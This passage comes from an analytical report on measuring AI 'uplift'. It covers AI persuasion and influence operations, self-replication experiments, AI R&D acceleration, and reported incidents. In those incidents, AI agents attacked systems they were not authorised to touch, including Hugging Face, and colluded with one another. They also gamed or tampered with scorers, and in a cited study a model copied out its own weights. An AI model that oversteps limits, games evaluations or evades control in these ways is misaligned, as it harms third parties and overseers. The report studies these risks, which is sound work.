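In the Yale study mentioned above, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure reach as well as persuasion. In two experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign videos. On one immigration question, both raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

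The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms, inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, at a total cost of $3.68 each. Assuming 5% of those people stayed persuaded, the cost was $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to talk reduced this to $53, and recruiting through a survey company reduced it to $48. They estimated $100 per persuaded voter for video ads on YouTube.

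The AI accounted for only about 5 cents of the $3.68. Nearly all the money was spent on getting people's attention, so making the AI free would have cut the cost by little more than 1%. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad offering $1, 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. If 5% of those 73 stayed persuaded, that is about 4 in every 10,000 people who saw the ad, close to the 5 in 10,000 that the researchers assumed for the YouTube video.

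The chatbot's lower cost per voter is doubtful. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect in the real world, but that a video would keep only 1%, the lowest of 12 expert estimates. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may persuade more of the people who talk to them.

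A company that already runs a popular chatbot can reach people much more easily. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models produce arguments for.

### What influence operations have achieved

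In real influence operations, AI often does routine work that a persuasion experiment would not measure. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) gives more detail on a campaign that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. The campaign's operators used ChatGPT to write posts, but also to extract usernames, format spreadsheets, polish their work reports and write code that automated logins. This probably saved them time, even if the posts were no more persuasive than before.

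OpenAI judges an operation's impact mainly by how far it spreads. It rated one operation, which it called Tech and Tariffs, as Category One on the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six levels. The activity stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. The scale lets investigators compare operations consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

Some operations get attention, though the AI may not be the reason. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the popularity of the accounts that posted the material was probably a main reason for the engagement, and that AI-generated content was not decisive by itself. In a scam that OpenAI called Date Bait, targeted advertising seemed to matter more. These cases resemble the limited-delivery version of the worked example, in which cheaper messages add nothing until the campaign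 reaches more readers.

Other operations still seem to need many people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports about a wider set of covert operations, which OpenAI described as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". AI may have made that effort more productive, but it evidently still took a lot of resources.

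Spread is also a poor measure for campaigns that seek credibility with a small audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. If the aim was to get journalists or officials to treat the institute as a serious source, persuading a few of them could matter more than getting thousands of likes.

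These reports can't show how much AI adds on average. Companies can report only the operations they detect, and they have an interest in showing that they stopped misuse early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were chosen as notable examples.

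The reports also lack a baseline, since nobody knows what the same operators would have achieved without AI. Researchers could roughly estimate AI's effect by comparing one operation's output, staff and audience before and after it adopted AI. They would still need to separate that effect from the effects of changes in the budget or the news.

### Why OpenAI removed persuasion and Google added it

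OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked risk in April 2025, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions for tracking a risk: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not explain whether persuasion met the other four. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

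Later evidence supports OpenAI on some of these conditions but not others. The effects of AI persuasion mostly fade, so the harm looks less permanent, except when people have already voted or given away money. Propaganda long predates AI, but no earlier tool could out-argue champion debaters. Researchers can measure changes in belief quite well, but they can't yet use those measurements to estimate large-scale harm.

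Chen and colleagues had criticised OpenAI's earlier persuasion test, which relied mainly on people's ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. Such ratings are rarely a good guide to whether a message changes anyone's mind, so OpenAI may have lost little useful information by dropping the test. But the criticism is a reason to use a better test, and later experiments show that one is possible.

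The threat reports give some support to OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release over testing beforehand, because popular accounts and targeted ads don't show up in a test of the model. Investigators can also look at what a whole group of accounts is doing, even if each message might seem harmless by itself.

But a company can monitor only its own products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. They can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no AI company can monitor them. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues improved a small open model by having a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as GPT-4o as released in August 2024. Monitoring also begins only once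 the public has the model, so a company can't use it to find out before release that a new model is unusually persuasive.

Google added its exploratory level for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, said the level put into practice the company's research on how AI manipulates people, and promised more work on measuring the risk. An advantage is that the level gives the company a reason to run studies like those by Akbulut and colleagues before a crisis.

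In its current framework, Google doesn't treat manipulation as an especially urgent danger. It advises against costly security measures for models that reach the manipulation level, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Slow, correctable harm would also fail to meet OpenAI's condition that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable. The two companies may therefore disagree mainly about whether a slow-moving risk belongs in a safety framework, and less about how dangerous manipulation is.

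Google's approach also leaves a large gap. Its manipulation level concerns people who interact with the model, but the audience for a typical influence operation sees posts on social media and never talks to the model. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test using AI to produce content for such campaigns. Even a test of AI-written posts would miss much of the help that OpenAI found in the June 2026 campaign, where ChatGPT also saved the operators time on logins and spreadsheets.

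## Does uplift apply to an AI that acts or replicates on its own?

Uplift is not much use for judging an AI system that causes harm nobody asked for. If the AI is the attacker, removing it removes the attack, so there is no attempt without AI to compare against.

Suppose p₁ is the probability that an AI system breaks into a company on its own initiative. If the system doesn't exist, it can't break in, so p₀ is zero and the formula becomes:

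uplift = p₁ − 0 = p₁

Uplift then equals the total probability of harm, and subtracting p₀ adds no information because p₀ is zero by definition. In a hacking trial p₀ can also be zero, but researchers learn that from the experiment, by watching novices fail.

Comparing a new model with existing ones doesn't solve the problem either. A criminal who can already download an equally capable model gains little from a second one, because he would use one or the other. But two AI systems that might act on their own could each cause a disaster. If each independently has a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%, so the second system nearly doubles the risk.

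### When a person is behind the attack

Uplift still works as a measure if a human decides that the AI should spread. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, distinguish people who deliberately release self-copying AI agents from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Criminals already use worms, programs that spread from one computer to another. These existing worms provide a baseline, and uplift is how much more a worm's author achieves with one that can find unfamiliar flaws and adapt to defenders.

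The same goes for a criminal who rents computers and runs a model on them to commit fraud. Researchers can ask how much he would have stolen without the model. Air and colleagues put the cost of suitable hardware for a small open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour, so poorly funded criminals could afford it.

The comparison becomes less useful once the copies can run without their owner. If the copies keep running after police arrest the criminal, they may attack people he never meant to harm. Uplift would not count this damage, just as it doesn't count attacks on off-limits targets in a hacking trial.

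### Testing replication in pieces

METR ran some of the first tests of autonomous replication in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. It gave simple agents 12 tasks related to obtaining resources, copying themselves and adapting to new problems. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, measures abilities that an AI would need to replicate on its own. According to Air and colleagues, the tests cover four areas: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

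That score is less alarming than it looks, because it allowed ten attempts at each task and required only one to succeed. An agent that succeeds 6.7% of the time has an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the same agent had to complete four stages with one attempt at each, it would finish about once in 50,000 tries. With ten attempts at each stage, it would finish about 6% of the time. Which figure is more realistic depends largely on whether a failed attempt costs money or alerts somebody.

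Passing the separate tests shows that no single skill is out of an agent's reach, but not that the agent can combine the skills, carry information from one stage to the next and recover from mistakes without help. A failure on one of the tests is reassuring only temporarily, because agents are improving. Air and colleagues report that success rates in AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

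In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed gave conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that a model can replicate. They add that fully realistic evidence may never exist for the most dangerous abilities, since no responsible researcher would release a self-copying model onto the internet to test it.

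### A complete copy

Air and colleagues tested the whole process in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a practice server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered questions. The table leaves out attempts in which the agent refused.

| Model doing the copying | What it copied | Attempts | Working copies |
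|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | A Qwen model | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | Itself | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models run on their companies' servers, so the researchers had them copy an open-weight Qwen model instead. Their scores measure how well they can install a model on a hacked machine. To replicate themselves, the Claude and GPT models would first have to steal or recreate their own weights, and the copies might need much more hardware than Qwen.

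The results for Opus 4.5 show why testing the skills separately can mislead. It took full control of the target in all 37 attempts, which would be a perfect score on a test of hacking alone, but it transferred the weights in 32 and got a working copy in only 6.

In a longer experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others across four countries within 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the researchers had set up each machine with an easily exploited flaw and without the defences a real company would have.

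For the number of copies to grow, each one must produce more than one working copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down:

new copies per copy = targets attempted × chance of success

At a success rate of 33%, a copy would have to attack more than three suitable targets. In the later stages of a separate chain experiment with Qwen3.5-122B, the rate fell to 6%, so a copy would have to attack about 17. A suitable target needs both powerful graphics processors and a flaw the agent can exploit, and few servers on the internet have both. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

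### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The agents in this experiment copied models because researchers told them to. To estimate the risk from an AI that acts by itself, evaluators also need to know whether it would try and whether it would get the chance:

probability of harm = chance of an opportunity × chance it tries, given the opportunity × chance it succeeds, given that it tries

Researchers call the last two terms propensity and capability. If any term is zero, the risk is zero. For example, a model poses no self-replication risk if it can copy itself but never tries, or if it tries but can't get out of the computer it runs on.

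Capability is the easiest to test, because evaluators can tell the model to do its best. They usually remove safeguards and exclude refusals from the results, as Air and colleagues did. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 requests in their study, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to 15% and understate what the model can do.

To learn about propensity, evaluators have to leave the choice to the model, and its behavior can depend heavily on the circumstances. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI, by contrast, had seen no spontaneous replication attempts in its tests by late 2025.

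A task can also give an agent a reason to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which agents manage the computing load of an AI service while an automatic process periodically shuts parts of it down. Making a copy would help with the job, so an agent that made one might have no wish to spread, but the copy could be just as hard to remove.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model gets 1,000 opportunities to misbehave and takes none, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the upper 95% limit with no events is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a million similar opportunities in real use would produce 3,000 attempts.

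Evidence about opportunity comes from the organisation that runs the model. Uuk and colleagues separate a model's capabilities and propensities from outside factors such as its permissions, its tools and the setting in which people use it. An auditor can examine these outside factors without testing the model, by checking which networks the model can reach and whether anyone would notice if it did something forbidden. But a model that is good at hacking can create some of its own opportunities, so an audit may become outdated when a better model arrives.

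METR examined all of this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents pursue their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic found overly broad permissions and unmonitored computing jobs, but he also found that the models were too bad at some essential steps to do meaningful damage yet.

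In its progress report for June, METR (2026) classified real incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how much it did to avoid detection. Neither scale depends on whether the agent achieved anything, so both measure propensity even in a clumsy model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which a model attacks a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI intended most of them to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which was not a target in the test. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6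 Sol.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports that its customers' data was not affected.

Their apparent motive was a better test score. METR had AI tools classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The tools found interest in the automatic scorer in 97 cases and interest in finding solutions to the task in 89. Many agents had already worked out the correct answer by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so these agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

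Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of 533 agents already communicating with one another, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, though a few declined on ethical grounds.

Some agents risked failing their own task to collect information for the others, so a wish for a higher score doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Of the 100 agents that METR classified, 21 gave helping their peers or the group as a reason. OpenAI lists four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents. An agent may therefore end a run with a different aim from the one a person gave it, which makes uplift harder to apply because it is measured against a fixed aim.

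The evidence on motive has serious weaknesses. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates and questions they could cover and could redact their report. They could not run the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although it was one of the models under investigation. They also had no time to check the classification of motives carefully. The evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger, because the investigators could quote it directly.

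### Four incidents with Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environments were connected by mistake. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its surroundings |
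|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
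| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped on realising that it wasn't |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic disclosed the first three of these incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It considered them closer to operational failures at the time, because Claude had regularly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that it had relied too much on Claude's own account. It now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

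Experiments support the change. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

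Like uplift studies, these experiments have a control condition, but the researchers keep the AI in every condition and vary its surroundings. This kind of comparison still works when nobody is using the AI to commit the harm.

How often models behave like this is harder to estimate. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it found three of the incidents. Dividing three by 141,000 wouldn't give the propensity, because many of those runs may have had no internet connection. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

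### Were these just badly designed tests?

Some early coverage described the Hugging Face attack as an AI trying too hard to complete its assigned task. A heading in Fortune (2026) claimed that the AI did not know it was hacking and was "just completing a task". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) treated the incident as a sign of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. On this view, people chose hacking tasks and set up the tests badly, and they should have expected the result, as with any dangerous tool.

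Considerable evidence supports this. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their models without the safeguards that customers' versions have. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. In OpenAI's later tests, adding the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

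The argument is most convincing for Opus 4.7. Its instructions didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack, and clues about authorisation made a large difference. A contractor with the same vague instructions might also have attacked the wrong company, although a careful one would have asked first.

It is much less convincing for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's instructions permitted the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents' reasoning shows that many of them understood this. The agents also did not increase OpenAI's ability to do something it wanted to do, since nobody there was trying to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that no human directed the attack.

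Models behave differently in the same test, which shows that training matters as well as the test. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which was true, so their 30% may overstate the danger in real use. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat for rewards did so in 38% of runs.

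Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, although AISI had given it internet access deliberately rather than through a configuration mistake.

Even if people are responsible for a bad test, the model may still have a dangerous propensity. Staff will misconfigure systems again, and some users will set impossible tasks without realising it. A company therefore needs to know what its models do in those conditions, whoever is to blame for them.

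The incidents are weaker evidence that models have lasting goals of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's agents tampered with their records, but in the cases METR saw, their stated reason was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. An agent's motive doesn't change the intrusion Hugging Face suffered, but it could affect what the agent does next. An agent that oversteps its limits to get a score might stop once it has the score, whereas one that wanted to survive or spread would have reason to continue.

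## Is faster AI research a form of uplift?

Faster AI research is uplift in the broad sense that AI helps people get more done, but it doesn't fit the definition companies use for weapons and cyberattacks. Here, AI helps an AI company's own researchers and engineers, who have no wish to hurt anyone. The danger is indirect, because their faster work may produce dangerous AI abilities before anyone has built safeguards.

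Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability to arrive in two years and needs 18 months to build a defence. At the usual pace, the defence is ready six months early. If AI progress doubles in speed, the ability arrives after one year and the defence is six months late, unless AI speeds up the defensive work too.

### Why companies treat it as a risk

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI put AI research in the same category as autonomous replication. Both involve a model doing long, complicated work without people, and both could result in more AI, or more powerful AI, than anyone had prepared for.

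METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. Anthropic also worries about fast progress in energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it tests only AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current models' strengths. It also expects that faster AI research could bring on the other threats very quickly. Google likewise treats AI research as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could make both misuse and loss of control more dangerous.

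### What each company measures

OpenAI's High threshold is the closest to ordinary uplift because it has human users (OpenAI's own researchers) and a baseline fixed in time (the same researchers in 2024). OpenAI's Critical threshold can instead depend on how quickly the company produces new models, regardless of how much help any one person received.

Google's levels for acceleration and automation measure different things. A model reaches the acceleration level only once Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially, and Google gives no number for "substantially". The automation level is about replacing whole teams. AI could speed up every team without being able to replace any of them, or it could replace a team without speeding up progress much because the team had mostly been waiting for computing power.

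Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence when assessing these levels, because it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. When it tests a model for misuse, by contrast, it has to allow for attackers who may work harder than its own evaluators to get results.

A model would meet Anthropic's threshold if it could replace the company's research staff at no more than about five times the cost. A doubled rate of progress would also meet it. The new rate must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

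### Why doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress

Anthropic explains the doubled rate with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power used for training grows threefold and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of it, for a ninefold "effective scale-up". Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years into one, and because the gains multiply, the scale-up is 81-fold (9 × 9).

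Anthropic adds that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers mainly improve the algorithms, and they need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labour doubles and research computing stays the same, software progress becomes about 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast. Applying this to Anthropic's example gives the following yearly gains.

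| | Training computing | Algorithms | Effective scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Researchers' output doubles | 3-fold | 5-fold | 15-fold |
| Rate of progress doubles through better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |

Going from a 9-fold to a 15-fold scale-up increases the rate of progress by only about 23%. An 81-fold scale-up would need three normal years of algorithmic improvement in one year, and by Greenblatt's formula researchers would have to produce more than seven times as much.

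Cotra (2026) reaches a similar answer in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. Using a formula that gives labour and computing equal weight, she estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. Sustaining that pace takes a larger speed-up because the easy ideas run out sooner, so she puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps tenfold. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

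Writing code faster may not speed up research by nearly as much. In a discussion of an estimate by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter considered people who spend half their time on work other than coding. If that work can't go any faster, even instant coding would at most double their output.

### Developers' own estimates

People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR showed this in a randomised trial in early 2025, with tools that are now long out of date. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

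The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

A developer who finishes a task with AI doesn't know how long it would have taken without AI. Checking and correcting a model's code may also feel easier than writing it, even when it takes longer. If Anthropic's staff now overestimated their speed by the same proportion, their reported twelvefold speed-up would be about eightfold. There is no strong reason to expect the same error with much better tools and different people, but the staff's reports are weak support for Cotra's estimate.

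METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that these probably did make developers faster, but that its method had become unreliable. Some developers wouldn't take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back tasks they wanted to do with it. AI presumably helps these people and tasks most, so leaving them out would make the measured speed-up too small. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

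A gain in speed can also overstate the gain in value. A developer might use AI to finish five small tasks in a day instead of one, but four of them may not have been worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a survey published in May. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions.

The same problem had affected one of Anthropic's safety arguments. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

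### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on staffing, computing and the performance of released and unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

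METR couldn't compare Anthropic with a similar company that had no AI, so it compared Anthropic with its own past. METR's main public measure was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results for the period since October 2025.

| Method | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
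|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An acceleration seems likely, since every estimate is above 1, but its size is much less certain. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An outsider who tracked only public models would therefore have seen less of the change.

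The index mostly covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% is a simple share of the extra speed, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, compared with 1.9 times with it, which gives an uplift ratio of about 1.6.

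Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, which would make the ratio about 1.3 at most. If AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that extra computing power would account for some of the acceleration. Research computing is separate from the computing used to train the final model, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether this happened.

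The two estimates may be hard to reconcile even with perfect data, because labour and computing multiply each other's effects. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling both doubles software progress. Taking away the extra labour would remove 63% of that gain, and taking away the extra computing would remove 54%. These add up to more than 100%, so any division of the credit between labour and computing is partly a choice. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made it more useful, some of the credit for the computing's effect also belongs to AI.

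Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, this included the reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

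### Anthropic says it has met its threshold

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered a speed-up above 2 plausible.

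METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

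Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks, in documents it filed before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It said explicitly that the decision did not depend on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the company's overall progress.

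Cotra had already concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. This is less clear on a literal reading of the policy's first comparison. If Anthropic would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, it would need about 2.4 times the old pace to double that, and METR's central estimate was 1.9. Current progress alone may therefore have fallen short of the threshold, in which case the answer would depend on Anthropic's forecasts.

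Forecasts can reveal an acceleration in research earlier than benchmarks can. Benchmarks measure finished models, so their scores show an acceleration only months after it began. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after the fact. But the public can't judge the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence.

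Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and detailed logs of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these logs for signs of wrongdoing by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

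### A user but no attacker

Two of the five assumptions behind uplift hold fairly well for AI research. The users have a settled aim, to build better models, and they can observe some of their success through benchmarks. But benchmarks measure capability, not harm. A participant who succeeds in a biology trial has done something that would be dangerous if a malicious person did it, whereas a researcher who makes training more efficient may have sped up the development of a dangerous model, a better defence, or both.

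The assumption that skill is scarce is only partly true, because researchers also need computing power. If experiments already take up all the available computers, doubling the staff's output may achieve little.

OpenAI compares its researchers with themselves in 2024, and METR compared Anthropic with its own earlier pace. Neither comparison has a control group, so OpenAI and METR have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. Randomly assigning half of a company's researchers to work without AI would solve this problem. But METR already struggled to find developers who would give up AI for single tasks, and a company racing its competitors would have even less reason to agree.

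The assumption of a human attacker doesn't hold for AI research, because an AI company's staff aren't trying to attack anyone. With biological weapons, evaluators can estimate an expected number of disasters by multiplying uplift by the number of people who might try an attack. A speed-up of 1.6 in AI research can't be converted in this way. It is more useful for estimating how much less time there will be to prepare.

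The original definition of uplift applies again if an attacker steals a model that automates AI research, because evaluators can ask how much more a hostile government could build with the stolen model than without it. Google warns that a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to develop much more powerful ones quickly. It therefore recommends stronger security for models at its automation level than for any others in its framework.

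## What if AI changes who attacks and what they want?

Uplift trials give every participant the same goal, so they can't show whether AI would make more people attack or change what attackers try to do. These effects could matter more than the change in success rates that the trials measure. Splitting the number of attempts in the earlier formula for expected harm into two terms gives:

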